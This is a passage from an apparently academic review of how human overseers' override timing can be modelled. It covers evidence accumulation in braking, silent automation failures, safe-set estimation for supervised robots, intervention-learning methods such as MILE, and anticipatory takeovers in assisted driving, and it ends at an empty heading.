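A constant drift suits a laboratory task in which the stimulus stays the same. On the road the evidence changes, so modellers let the drift change with it, for example in proportion to looming. Markkula and colleagues describe three stages. While the vehicle ahead is far away, looming is too weak to add anything to the total. As it comes closer, the total climbs slowly and when the driver brakes depends largely on noise. Drivers who were watching all along can brake at any point in this second stage, which explains why they differ so much. Close to a collision, looming is so strong that the total rises rapidly and everyone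 brakes after a short delay, including drivers who have only just looked up.

Evidence can also count against acting. In videos of some of the latest reactions, the vehicle ahead signalled to leave the motorway and then stopped in its lane. The turn signal had given the driver a reason not to brake. Markkula and colleagues call this observation anecdotal, and they compared only the general pattern of the accumulation model with their data, without fitting the model. But an overseer could easily react late for the same reason when a robot appears to be correcting itself.

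The boundary may also fall as time runs out, so that a person eventually acts on evidence that would not have moved them earlier. If the boundary is fixed, every override by the same person rests on the same total of evidence, but if it falls, an override just before a deadline may show that the overseer had run out of time. The objection behind it may then be no stronger than one that had left them waiting a few seconds before.

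In all these versions the running total depends on the past, which a model based only on the current state ignores. Two overseers looking at the same robot in the same state can differ in how close they are to stepping in, because one has watched it drift for ten seconds and the other has just looked up.

### When the clock starts

An accumulation model still needs a starting point. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022), another paper from Waymo, measures response time from the moment of surprise, as Dinparastdjadid and colleagues do, and links that time to the build-up of evidence. In its model, only evidence that contradicts the driver's expectations adds up, and the driver brakes or swerves once that evidence has changed their belief enough.

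Brake lights show the difference. When the car ahead brakes for a red light that both drivers can see, the second driver already expects it and may have begun to slow down before the brake lights come on, so it would make little sense to time a reaction from them. On an open motorway with no traffic ahead, the same lights are a surprise, and the reaction is timed from when they come on. In another of their examples, a car approaches on a side road and fails to give way. The driver on the main road may have seen it for a long time, but the reaction is timed from the moment when the car is still going and can no longer stop comfortably.

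Engström and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure for annotating video. Two annotators mark when the first surprising evidence appears and when the driver can be certain of the conflict. For a car closing in on another, the second moment is when the image of the car ahead grows at 0.05 radians per second. The time between the two moments, called the ramp-up time, measures how fast the evidence arrives. A linear model then predicts the response time from the ramp-up time.

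Engström and colleagues applied the method to 36 crashes and near-crashes in which the driver was closing in on the vehicle ahead. Response times were longer when the surprising evidence built up more slowly, a pattern that a fixed reaction time cannot produce. The result is not fully independent evidence, because they chose the looming value of 0.05 partly for its good fit, and they call it somewhat arbitrary. In five of the events, the driver reacted before looming reached that value, so they had to extrapolate its later course.

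If reaction time is measured from the moment of surprise, its starting point depends on what the overseer expected the machine to do. When a robot swerves towards a table leg, a newcomer is surprised at once, while someone who has watched it turn away fifty times is surprised only when it fails to turn. The two may override at different moments even though they have the same objection and react equally fast.

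But an overseer can also object without being surprised, because they may already know that a robot is about to do something they dislike when they stop it. Engström and colleagues limit their method to urgent conflicts, because in other situations nobody has to respond at once and response times mean little. Many overrides outside traffic are not urgent, such as stopping a software agent that is writing a poor report.

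### How well accumulation models predict

*Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply accumulation models to traffic, including braking, steering, overtaking and crossing the road on foot. Seven of these compare accumulation with a rule that triggers a response when a momentary cue reaches a fixed level. The results support accumulation in five, show a partial improvement in one, and support the fixed-level rule in one. In one of the five, when drivers steering towards a bend began to correct their course depended on how fast the error had grown, which the fixed-level rule does not predict.

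This is limited evidence against the momentary-state model. Only three of the five publications fitted both kinds of model to the same data. The other two compared predicted and observed patterns without fitting any models. Two of the five analyse the same recordings, and the other three share an author, who also co-wrote the review. Of all 28 publications, 23 share at least one author with the review.

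Accumulation models also don't consistently outperform other kinds of models. In one study of braking, they fitted response times better than fixed levels of looming did, but an ordinary regression fitted them better still. In a study of pedestrians, a model with a perceptual threshold matched crossing decisions in more conditions than an accumulation model did, though the researchers had taken the accumulation model from earlier work without refitting it. Bontje and colleagues recommend accumulation as a promising replacement for fixed reaction times in traffic simulations, and advise modellers to check whether it outperforms the alternatives in each application.

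How researchers fit these models is a bigger problem for anyone interpreting a particular overseer's overrides. Half of the publications estimate one set of parameters from all participants together, and a curve fitted to a mixture of cautious and relaxed drivers may describe neither group. Only ten publications test an accumulation model on data not used to fit it, and many of the models in the rest could fit well partly because their parameters are flexible.

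Falling boundaries have mixed support. One research group used them to model overtaking decisions, then found a year later that a fixed boundary fitted the same data about as well. Two other publications report separate boundary estimates for different situations. In both, people needed the least evidence when the approaching vehicle was neither very near nor very far away in time. None of the falling boundaries in the reviewed models can produce that pattern. For now, a learner has no good reason to assume that overseers need steadily less evidence as time runs out.

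A model that predicts only the timing of a single action cannot distinguish a lower boundary from a higher starting point. If an overseer is already suspicious of a robot, their total starts closer to the boundary, and they override early. An overseer who starts neutral but tolerates less will override just as early. Most override data contain the timing of only one action, because overseers who let the machine carry on make no response to record.

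In the review, a model of real crashes and near-crashes fit the data better when it still counted looming during glances away from the road, but with less weight. Safe-D National UTC (2021), a US research centre, also found that the angle of a driver's last glance away from the road played a critical part in their decision. An overseer's attention may therefore be a matter of degree, and a learner that treats the overseer as either watching or not watching could lose some of the evidence.

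### Silent failures of automation

Bontje and colleagues excluded takeovers from automation, so their review offers little evidence about people who supervise a machine. The closest research is on silent failures, in which the automation stops working without an alert. In *How do drivers respond to silent automation failures*, Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues studied adaptive cruise control, which normally slows the car to keep a set distance from the vehicle ahead.

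In a moving simulator, 49 drivers followed a van at 100 km/h. On the first drive they used ordinary cruise control, which only holds the speed, so they had to brake whenever the van did. On the second drive they used adaptive cruise control with a gap of 2.5 seconds. The van braked six times on each drive. The adaptive system handled four of these events and did nothing in the third and the sixth.

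Drivers took significantly longer to brake when the adaptive system failed than when they had only ordinary cruise control. With both systems, they braked sooner when the van braked harder. They also reacted faster to the second failure than to the first, presumably because they now knew the system could fail.

Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues explain the delays with an accumulation model in which the evidence is unexpected looming:

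dA/dt = k · (actual looming − expected looming) − m + noise

Here A is the running total, and the driver brakes when it reaches 1. Looming is again inverse tau. The gain k sets how strongly unexpected looming counts, and m stands for all other evidence for and against braking.

A simple case shows what the equation implies for latency. Leave out m and the noise, and let a driver who expects no looming look up when a collision is T seconds away at a constant closing speed. Looming is then 1/(T − t) after t seconds, and the total reaches 1 at

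t = T · (1 − e^(−1/k))

Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues first set k to 2.7, which best fitted the average reaction times from five earlier simulator experiments. With that value, the driver's latency is a fixed share of the time left before the collision, about 31%. The driver brakes after 1.5 seconds if the collision is five seconds away and after 0.6 seconds if it is two seconds away.

They proposed two explanations for the extra delay with adaptive cruise control. In the first, the driver expects the system to brake and knows how the gap would change if it did, so only looming beyond what the driver expects counts as evidence. In the second, supervising the system makes the driver less alert, which lowers k. In both cases, evidence accumulates more slowly and the driver brakes later.

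With k at 2.7, the models got the general pattern right but predicted reactions 0.7 to 0.9 seconds slower than the real ones. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues suggest that their drivers reacted faster because they met the same kind of event repeatedly, whereas the earlier experiments had used only first, surprising events. The error is large compared with the delays themselves, so it is risky to apply a latency model to a new group of overseers without new measurements.

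They also compared the accumulation models with an older rule by Seppelt and Lee, in which the driver brakes 1.5 seconds after the time to collision falls to four seconds. For adaptive cruise control, the rule's predictions were very close to those of the models. A fixed delay can therefore predict averages reasonably well if it starts when danger reaches a set level, but this rule does not cover manual driving or the variation between drivers.

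Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues refitted the model to the drive with ordinary cruise control and obtained a k of 4.8. The explanation based on expectations then predicted the average delays with adaptive cruise control without further adjustment, but the explanation based on alertness needed a new k of 1.6. In the simple case above, still leaving out m and the noise, that drop in k would raise the driver's delay from about 19% to 46% of the time left.

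The second explanation scored better on a standard measure that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters (260.4 against 266.4, where lower is better), mainly because it matched the wide spread of reaction times more closely. But it also predicted that the extra delay would shrink markedly as the van braked harder, which the experiment did not clearly show. Nobody measured the drivers' alertness, and the short drive may not have reduced it.

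The drivers' own accounts support the explanation based on expectations. Asked what had first alarmed them, 27 of the 49 said the system had not handled the situation as they expected. Another 12 mentioned that the van had come too close. Nine had not noticed a failure. If those nine braked, they were responding to the van and not judging the automation.

The experiment has other limits. Every driver used ordinary cruise control first, so all of them had practised braking for the van before the adaptive system failed. The van always braked on stretches with a single lane, which gave drivers a hint about when to expect it. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues think the delay in real supervision may be longer than they found.

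The two explanations differ in what a learner can infer from the seconds before the override. If the driver was waiting for the system to brake, they accepted the closing gap only on the condition that braking would follow. A method that treats every step without an override as approval, as Spencer and colleagues' does, would learn that the gap itself was fine. If the driver was merely less alert, those seconds are weak evidence of what they accepted.

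In *Modeling takeover decisions in driving automation*, Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to separate such causes by fitting a drift–diffusion model to takeovers by 64 drivers, who each completed eight simulator trials. Conditions such as speed and lighting changed the drift. Experienced drivers had higher and steadier boundaries, and drivers who believed the automation was less reliable had shorter non-decision times.

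However, Sheng and colleagues chose which part of the model each factor would affect before fitting it. Their results show that this division can reproduce the data, but other divisions might do so too. In their model, confidence in the automation delays a takeover by lengthening the non-decision time, whereas in Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues' first explanation it slows the build-up of evidence. A single logged override fits either account, so a learner would need to see the same overseer respond at several levels of urgency to tell them apart. A longer non-decision time adds the same delay at every level, while slower accumulation adds more delay when the danger grows slowly.

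## Early overrides as forecasts: models of the overseer's safe set

Latency can only make an override later, so an early override has to come from a forecast. McPherson and colleagues model this forecast for people who watch several robots at once and rescue any that seem about to crash. They start from a type of safety controller that lets a robot follow any plan until the last moment it can still avoid an obstacle, then steers it away. They propose that human overseers do much the same, except that people may misjudge when that moment comes and may want a safety margin.

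### The last moment to turn

The keep-out set contains the states in which the robot has hit an obstacle. The backward-reachable set also includes every state from which the robot might hit one no matter how well it steers. A car driving at 100 km/h towards a wall one metre away is in this set, although it hasn't hit anything yet. All other states make up the safe set, where some way of steering is sure to avoid a collision.

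Engineers find the edge of the safe set with a value function V. Let l(x) be the distance from the robot to the obstacle in state x, counted as negative inside the obstacle. Suppose that from x onwards the robot steers away as well as it can, while disturbances such as wind push it towards the obstacle as hard as they can. If x*(t) is the resulting path, V is the closest approach on it:

V(x) = min over t ≥ 0 of l(x*(t))

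V measures only the worst moment of the path, whereas the value function in reinforcement learning adds up rewards. If V is 2 metres, the robot can still stay 2 metres away from the obstacle. If V is negative, a collision may be unavoidable. The edge of the safe set is where V equals zero.

McPherson and colleagues use simulated robots called Dubins cars, which drive forward at a constant speed and can only steer. For these, the last moment is easy to work out in a simple case. A car heads straight for the centre of a round obstacle of radius r, and its tightest turn is a circle of radius ρ. It just escapes if that circle touches the obstacle without overlapping it, which means it must start turning when its distance from the obstacle's centre is

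d = √(r² + 2rρ)

A car with a 3-metre turning radius, heading straight at an obstacle with a 1-metre radius, must start turning at least 2.65 metres from the obstacle's centre to miss it. An overseer who knew this and reacted instantly could wait until the car reached that distance before intervening.

### Estimating the overseer's safe set

In the model, the overseer judges safety by their own value function, which is based on how they think the robot moves. They override when they believe the robot can no longer keep a margin of μ metres from the obstacle. The ideal overseer is always cautious enough to act before the robot leaves the true safe set.

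Real people don't act at exactly the same level each time. McPherson and colleagues therefore assume that the values at the moments of override follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². For p independent overrides at states x₁ to xₚ, the likelihood is

(2πσ²)^(−p/2) · exp(−Σⱼ (V(xⱼ) − μ)² / 2σ²)

The best estimates are the average and the variance of the observed values:

μ̂ = (1/p) Σⱼ V(xⱼ)

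σ̂² = (1/p) Σⱼ (V(xⱼ) − μ̂)²

If an overseer stops four robots at values of 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.1 metres, the estimated margin is 0.75 metres, with a standard deviation of about 0.27. A rule that made overrides more likely at higher values would not work here, because it would predict that people intervene as far from the obstacle as possible.

These estimates require V, which depends on what the overseer believes about the robot. McPherson and colleagues compute a library of value functions in advance, one for each of several maximum turning rates. They estimate μ and σ² for each and keep the candidate with the highest likelihood. With these estimates, the likelihood reduces to (2πeσ̂²)^(−p/2), which is highest for the candidate with the smallest σ̂². The method therefore selects the belief about the robot under which the overrides occur at the most similar values of V.

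With only a few similar approaches to learn from, this choice may lead the learner to conclude too readily that the overseer thinks the robot is clumsy. For the car heading straight at the obstacle, the value at distance d is √(d² + ρ²) − ρ − r, which changes more slowly with distance when ρ is large. The same scatter in position therefore produces less scatter in value if the learner assumes a clumsier robot. Overrides from many different angles can correct for this, because a wrong candidate will fit some of them badly.

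McPherson and colleagues also suggest two restrictions: the overseer never believes the robot to be more agile than it is, and μ is never negative.

### Testing the model on people

In the user study, participants first drove a simulated robot with the keyboard for one minute. They then watched robots drive towards an obstacle and chose where to intervene to avoid a crash. The researchers used the resulting 440 overrides to fit a safe set for each person. The candidate turning rates ranged from 0 to 3 radians per second, and the true maximum was 1.

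Next, participants supervised teams of robots crossing a screen with ten obstacles. The robots failed to detect an obstacle 20% of the time, and participants had to spot these failures from the robots' movement. They could remove an obstacle for half the penalty of a crash, but a new one then appeared elsewhere. An override counted as a false positive if all nearby robots had detected the obstacle and would have avoided it.

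When the robots detected an obstacle, they turned away at the edge of one of three safe sets. The standard set used the robots' true dynamics, so they turned at the last moment. The learned set was fitted to the participant. The conservative set also used the true dynamics, but with the obstacle doubled in size. The idea behind the learned set is that if robots always turn at the edge of the overseer's own safe set, a robot that crosses it must have failed to detect the obstacle, so an ideal overseer never makes an unnecessary override.

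| Safe set | Average false positives | Compared with standard | Predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.54 | 100% | 100% |
| Learned | 7.31 | 58.3% | 55.4% |
| Conservative | 4.68 | 37.3% | 29% |

The learned set (p = 0.0328) and the conservative set (p < 0.01) both reduced false positives significantly compared with the standard set, and did not differ significantly from each other. The learned set did not clearly increase trust (p = 0.21), and participants had no clear preference between it and the conservative set (p = 0.8).

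McPherson and colleagues list twelve participants, but the degrees of freedom in their main test correspond to eleven, and they describe eleven fitted safe sets. They excluded people whose fitted danger zone did not cover all of the true one, which may explain the missing participant. The test of trust appears to include only ten. These samples are small for a model meant to capture differences between individuals.

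The predictions in the last column come from the 440 overrides. If a participant overrode a robot at a state that a controller considers safe, robots using that controller will keep visiting such states and causing false positives. The standard safe set contained 397 of the override states and the conservative set contained 115, or 29% as many, which is the predicted figure. McPherson and colleagues did not count the states in the learned set. They assumed it would contain half of the 440, or 220, because its edge is at the average of each person's overrides. The agreement with the observed figures supports the idea that people act around a boundary, but it is weak evidence that the method found each person's own boundary, because the figures are totals and averages across participants.

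The conservative set also weakens the case for fitting a safe set to each overseer, because it kept the robots far from every obstacle and worked at least as well without any data on the overseer. The learned set did produce shorter detours for nine of the eleven participants. The researchers could also have made the learned set more cautious by having the robots turn at μ + 2σ instead of μ, which should avoid more than 97% of the states where people had intervened.

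In 397 of 440 cases (about 90%), people intervened while the robot could still have turned away without help. They had been told to prevent a crash and could see the robot heading for an obstacle, so this doesn't show how often overseers forecast in ordinary supervision. *Towards Mutual Understanding between Mortals and Machines in Motion for Safety* (McPherson, 2022), a dissertation that develops the same work, compares this part of the study to a game of chicken, in which the moment when people flinch shows which states alarm them.

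McPherson and colleagues base the model on evidence that people predict motion by a noisy mental simulation, so it doesn't require people to solve equations in their heads. They do not set out to test the simulation theory. According to *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex*, a study of how monkeys follow moving objects, researchers still disagree about how much people rely on simulation rather than simpler shortcuts. A driver could also sense the edge of the safe set more directly. *Time for Space and the Stability of Prospective Control* describes a theory by Fajen in which drivers compare their current braking with the braking they need, and keep the needed braking within what they can manage.

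### Clumsy robots and wide objections

An early override shows roughly where the overseer thinks the situation stops being recoverable. That point depends both on what the overseer objects to and on what they believe the robot can do. An overseer with a small forbidden set who thinks the robot is clumsy can therefore intervene at the same point as one with a large forbidden set who thinks it is agile.

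The round obstacle illustrates this. The three overseers below have no latency and no extra margin, and their numbers are invented. The last two columns give the distance left before the car is level with the obstacle's centre.

| What the overseer believes | Forbidden radius | Believed turning radius | Override if the car heads for the centre | Override if it would pass 1.5 m to one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
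| The car is clumsy | 1 m | 4 m | 3 m | None |
| The car is agile | 2 m | 1.25 m | 3 m | 1.7 m |
| The car can turn on the spot | 3 m | 0 m | 3 m | 2.6 m |

If every car heads straight for the centre, the learner cannot tell these overseers apart, even though the largest forbidden area is nine times the size of the smallest. Cars that pass to one side reveal the difference, because the first overseer lets them go if they will miss its forbidden area.

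The margin μ, like the fixed margin in metres in the corridor, can be mistaken for a wider objection. Here, comparing different paths doesn't help tell them apart, because wanting 1 metre of clearance around a 1-metre obstacle and objecting to the whole 2-metre circle lead to the same override on every path. McPherson and colleagues did not have to separate the two because they had told people which obstacles to protect and only wanted to prevent false positives. A learner trying to work out the forbidden set doesn't start with that knowledge.

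A similar confusion arises in learning from demonstrations. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) examine methods that infer a constraint from the paths of experts who never violate it. They prove that, with a perfect algorithm and enough variety in the demonstrations, such a method finds the whole backward-reachable set, which contains every state from which failure is inevitable, and not just the failure states. An expert who avoids trees also avoids every position from which hitting a tree is inevitable, so the demonstrations are the same whether the rule forbids only the trees or those positions as well.

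Qadri and colleagues learned constraints for two simulated cars, using about 200 pairs of start and goal positions around a round obstacle. The learned constraint was close to the obstacle's actual shape for the more agile car and larger for the less agile one. If engineers transferred the larger constraint to the more agile car, that car would avoid places it could cross safely. The same could happen when a company replaces a robot with a better one but keeps the restrictions learned from old overrides.

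As a possible remedy, Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations with several kinds of dynamics and forbidding only the states that every learned constraint rules out. This is harder with overrides, because the edge of the safe set depends on the dynamics the overseer believes in. Giving the robot better steering won't change the overrides until the overseer notices the improvement. People may learn such limits fairly quickly, though. In *Drivers' decision-making when attempting to cross an intersection*, drivers needed on average between one and four blocks of twelve practice trials to adjust to a new limit on braking or acceleration. McPherson and colleagues gave their participants one minute of free driving, so some of them may still have been revising their beliefs when they overrode the robot. Even with an extremely agile robot, the method would recover the obstacle plus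 the margin.

Another option is to measure the beliefs separately. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) presents an algorithm that uses a person's behaviour on tasks with known goals to estimate how they think the system moves, then uses that estimate to infer what they want in new tasks. Behaviour that looks like poor judgement may be nearly optimal given the person's mistaken beliefs. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) recovers an agent's internal model, including false beliefs, from how it forages for rewards. For overrides, calibrating on a known boundary, as suggested for the corridor, could also provide an estimate of the turning rate the overseer believes the system has, though that estimate would also reflect any latency the model leaves out.

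### Reaction time as noise

McPherson and colleagues attribute the scatter around μ to observation errors or variation in reaction time. A bell curve is reasonable for observation errors because they can make an obstacle look nearer or farther than it is. But reaction time can only delay an override, so it shifts the whole curve towards the obstacle, and collecting more overrides doesn't correct the average.

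The shift can be large. Suppose an overseer wants 1 metre of clearance from an obstacle with a 1-metre radius and believes the car's turning radius is 4 metres. They decide to act when the car is 4.47 metres from the obstacle's centre, but at 3 metres per second, a half-second delay brings it to 2.97 metres. An overseer who wanted no clearance and had no delay would have acted at 3 metres, so a learner that ignores the delay estimates that this overseer wants no clearance.

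Either a delay or ordinary scatter could have caused the 43 overrides that came after the robot had left the true safe set, so they don't settle whether this happened in the study. The shape of the distribution would be better evidence, since variable delays should produce a longer tail on the late side. The exclusion rule may have removed part of that tail, because it dropped participants whose overrides suggested too much faith in the robot.

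The bias is mostly harmless for the study's purpose, because the robots could avoid alarming people just by turning before the point at which people usually act, and the measurement of that point already includes the delay. The bias matters when the learner uses the same point to infer what the overseer would forbid, or when the robots' speed changes.

A better model would separate the decision to override from the action. The learner could evaluate V where the robot was half a second before the override, rather than where the override occurred, and average over a realistic range of positive delays. If overseers accumulate evidence as drivers do, that range would have to vary with urgency. Zhu and colleagues already assume that delay only makes overrides later. While collecting data, they saw experts fail to react in time or wait to see whether the machine would recover, and some took over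 too late to prevent a crash.

### Comparing actions

MILE, the method by Korkmaz and Bıyık, has no boundary in space. It compares actions, and because the overseer has to decide before the robot acts, the robot's side of the comparison comes from the overseer's mental model of its policy. If a is the overseer's preferred action in state s and a′ is the robot's expected action, the chance of an override is

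P(override | a, s) = Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c)

Here E is the average over the actions the overseer thinks the robot might take, and c is the effort of intervening. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution function, turns the result into a probability, which is called a probit rule. The probability is 50% when the advantage of the overseer's action equals the effort, and about 84% when the advantage is one unit larger. The overseer's preferred action also varies, with better actions more likely, so the full model averages over it.

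With invented values for the jar at the edge of the counter, breaking a glass jar loses 4 points, knocking over a plastic one loses 1, and c is 1. The overseer would steer around the jar, losing no points. If they think the robot has a 50% chance of hitting the glass jar, their action is better by 2 points on average, and the chance of an override is 84%. For a plastic jar with the same chance of being hit, the advantage is half a point and the chance of an override is 31%. The chance is also 31% for the glass jar if the overseer thinks the robot will hit it only one time in eight. If overrides are rare, the overseer may not mind the outcome or may trust the robot to avoid it, so beliefs and objections can be confused in MILE too.

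MILE tries to learn both the overseer's mental model of the robot and the overseer's preferred behaviour, with a neural network for each. The second network becomes the robot's new policy. MILE models the overseer's choices with an exponential rule, under which the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities, so it needs no separate reward or value function. It trains the networks to predict the steps at which the overseer intervenes, and trains the policy to copy the actions the overseer takes.

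On a real robot arm that had to fit a block through a tight hole, the policy reached 80% success after four rounds of three runs each. In simulation, Korkmaz and Bıyık used MILE's own rule to decide when the artificial overseers would intervene. This favours MILE over methods that make other assumptions, so the simulated results provide little evidence about human timing.

The MILE study with ten people is more relevant. Participants first watched three runs of the initial policy and could then take over whenever they liked. MILE predicted interventions better than a rule that always predicted none, and better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds. But people intervened about 30 to 40% of the time, so many of the steps MILE had to predict probably came in the middle of a takeover, when an intervention is easier to predict than at its start.

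MILE also implies that an overseer who reliably overrides well before the last moment to turn must want extra clearance or doubt that they can react in time, though Korkmaz and Bıyık do not test this. When the car is still 6 metres from the obstacle, driving straight for one more step is almost as good as turning now if good steering follows, because the overseer can still turn the car later. The difference in value between the two actions becomes large only near the last moment to turn, and the effort of overriding, c, delays the override further. To explain reliably early overrides, the values in Q would have to include the overseer's preference for clearance or doubt about reacting in time.

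Some early overrides would still occur by chance. A 2.3% probability of override at each step gives a 90% chance of at least one override within 100 steps. The prediction therefore depends on how finely the recording divides time, and the learner has to adjust c to match. Korkmaz and Bıyık set c separately for each task, from 3 to 150, so c is not a direct measure of effort.

The MILE paper acknowledges that its method assumes the overseer has an accurate mental model of the robot. In some tasks the method adds the previous three steps to the current state, but this is too short to represent a person who waits to see whether the robot will recover. It is also doubtful that people take over because their own action is clearly better. When Teegavarapu and colleagues checked the corrections people made to simulated robots, the human action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9% of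 cases. People might still have believed that their actions were better, but then the values in the rule describe the overseer's opinion and not the real consequences. People may also override a robot because it has stopped making progress, even if its next action looks harmless.

### Applying the correction to the forecast

If an overseer acts on a forecast, the states they object to lie ahead of the override. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) use this idea in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*. Their interface shows the overseer where the robot will go in the next second if it keeps repeating its current action. When the overseer steps in, the learner treats the overseer's action as preferred to the robot's, both in the current state and in the next few predicted states.

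In a driving simulator with a human overseer, the policy succeeded in 76% of test runs, compared with 46% for the best alternative, and needed fewer steps of human control. In a separate test with an artificial overseer, success fell from 81% to 42% when the learner copied the corrections without also applying them to predicted states.

The learner performed best when it predicted four steps ahead, or 0.4 seconds, and got worse when it looked further. Turning left may be correct now but wrong a second later, when the car has reached a different part of the road. Looking further ahead therefore covers more of the dangerous states but makes the assumed corrections less accurate, and Cai and colleagues prove a bound on the policy's performance that reflects this tradeoff.

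Cai and colleagues' forecast also differs from the one in the safe-set model. If a car heading for a wall is expected to continue straight, the forecast is a crash, even when the car has plenty of room to turn. An overseer who judges by the predicted path may stop the car at that point, while one who judges by whether it can still escape will wait. In Cai and colleagues' setup, the learner knows which path the overseer saw. With an ordinary override, the learner would first have to work out which of these forecasts the overseer was making.

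## Drivers who take over before anything goes wrong

McPherson and colleagues could treat early overrides as forecasts of a crash because they had told participants to prevent crashes. Drivers on public roads have no such instruction. They may take over because they expect the car to fail, because their exit is coming up, or because they feel like driving.

### Proactive and reactive control

Braver's dual mechanisms account distinguishes two ways people keep their behaviour in line with a goal. Proactive control means keeping the goal in mind and preparing before anything demands a response, while reactive control means recalling the goal only once something calls for it. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* describes the first as preparatory and the second as working just in time. *Tempering Proactive Cognitive Control by Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* likens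 them to early selection and late correction.

A driver using proactive control watches the side road and keeps a foot near the brake when approaching a junction, while one using reactive control may be thinking about something else until a car pulls out.

These terms describe how the person is prepared, not when they override, so an early override doesn't prove proactive control. The driver with a foot near the brake may never need to press it, and the one thinking about dinner may still notice the other car rolling forward and brake in time.

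Preparation probably changes the latency L as well as the forecast margin M. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled, drivers who could anticipate an alert responded about half a second faster. L and M were independent in the corridor example, but an overseer who sees trouble coming is likely to have a larger M and a smaller L. If the learner measures L with sudden faults, it will overestimate the latency of overrides that the overseer was ready for. Since the learner can infer only L − M from the stops, it will overestimate the margin by the same amount.

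### Acting on early signs in traffic

Stahl, Donmez and Jamieson defined anticipatory driving in 2014 as recognising a familiar traffic situation from its cues and positioning the vehicle for what will probably happen next. Researchers can't observe a driver's forecast directly, so they look for pre-event actions, which are control actions the driver takes before a conflict begins. Stahl (2015) showed in a driving simulator that these actions are a workable measure of anticipation.

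In *Anticipatory Driving in Automated Vehicles*, He, DeGuzman and Donmez applied it to a simulated car that steers and keeps its distance by itself. In one scenario, the participant's car is in the left lane and approaches two slower vehicles in the right lane, a truck and a car following it. The truck slows down, and the gap between the two shrinks for about eleven seconds. The following car then signals left and pulls out in front of the participant. The shrinking gap is the cue, and the event starts with the signal, because until then the other driver might have waited for the participant to pass.

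In this scenario, He and colleagues counted braking, accelerating, changing the set speed or switching off the cruise control as a pre-event action if the driver did it before the signal. They also recorded pre-event preparations, such as moving a foot to a pedal or hovering a finger over a button. To avoid counting accidental movements, they required at least one glance at the cues.

The 16 experienced drivers had held a licence for more than eight years, and the 16 novices for less than three. Each drove through four scenarios, and half of each group could also do a search task on a touchscreen. Drivers acted before the event in 25 of the 128 scenarios and only prepared to act in another 13. Eleven drivers did neither in any scenario.

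When He and colleagues counted actions and preparations together, the odds of anticipatory behaviour were about three times as high for experienced drivers as for novices. The search task cut the odds to about a third. Experienced drivers did not look at the cues significantly more than novices, so they may have understood the cues better. They also reported less complacency about everyday automated devices, which could explain part of the difference. For actions alone, neither experience nor the search task had a significant effect.

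Experienced drivers tended to prepare earlier than novices but did not take over earlier. They may have been waiting to see whether the situation would develop as expected, He and colleagues suggest. If a driver expects trouble and hovers over the button for five seconds, but the car handles the situation, an ordinary log records no override. A method that treats the lack of an override as approval will then count those seconds in the car's favour. A camera on the driver's hands and feet would catch at least some of these moments.

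When drivers anticipated an event, the odds that they acted, rather than only preparing, were about 5.5 times as high with the search task as without it. Drivers doing the task first looked at the cues 2.7 seconds later on average, so they may have had too little time to wait and see what happened. An early override may reflect a lack of time to assess the situation rather than a stronger objection.

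The automation could handle every event without help, but He and colleagues did not tell participants this, and an earlier practice drive had included a failure. None of the 25 actions was needed to avoid a crash, but they were not necessarily all false alarms. The car began to slow down only after the event had started, and some drivers may have disliked that in itself. Drivers rated the system 0.14 points less useful, on a scale from −2 to 2, after drives in which they had acted or prepared early.

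The cues in the four scenarios appeared 8 to 14 seconds before the event on average, much longer than the 0.4 seconds that worked best for Cai and colleagues' learner. If an overseer brakes because a truck is slowing in the next lane, such a learner may never apply the correction to the states the overseer wants to avoid.

Supervising a machine may also make people anticipate less. In an earlier simulator study by Merat and Jamson, described by He and colleagues, a traffic light ahead changed to red. Drivers in ordinary cars braked before the car in front did, whereas drivers in automated cars braked only after it had.

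### What recordings show

*Takeover Context Matters* (Yang, McKerral and colleagues, 2023) cites *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2020) as evidence that on public roads, where events aren't staged, drivers start far more takeovers than the machine does, and that the takeovers drivers start are usually less critical.

*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* is based on 290 non-critical cases in which drivers switched off Autopilot on highways. Drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time with Autopilot on than when driving manually. The longest and most frequent of these glances were down or at the centre console and unrelated to driving. Of these, 22% lasted more than two seconds, long enough for a car at 100 km/h to travel about 56 metres. Driving-related glances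 away from the road were less frequent with Autopilot on.

Drivers who look around less for driving purposes have less information to predict what will happen, so their not taking over during the long glances is also weaker evidence of approval. But the model covers only non-critical disengagements, so it can't be used to estimate what share of all disengagements are non-critical or determine where drivers look before an emergency.

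Yang and colleagues studied 739 takeovers by 16 men, eight driving Teslas with Autopilot and eight driving Cadillacs with a similar system, Super Cruise. They used an algorithm to group the takeovers by how the car moved in the following ten seconds. In about 63% of cases, the car stayed at a nearly constant highway speed with little change in steering. In another 23%, the driver braked strongly from a similar speed. The remaining 14% happened in slow traffic close behind another vehicle, and the driver then accelerated, steered sharply or did both.

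Drivers who braked from highway speed were often about to leave the highway or reach slow traffic, so many of these overrides were probably anticipatory. In slow traffic, drivers often took over after Super Cruise had braked hard or Autopilot had made a large steering movement. Yang and colleagues attribute most of these takeovers to unwanted actions by the system. So the overrides that look most like objections were mostly reactions to what the system had done, while many of the early ones may have had more to do with the route. Nobody asked the drivers why they took over, so these reasons are inferences from the car's movement and surroundings.

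In 2,031 of the takeovers Wang and Zhou studied, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. We would expect this pattern if drivers acted before the worst moment, but also if they reacted late, because braking takes time to stop the car from closing in.

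### What drivers say

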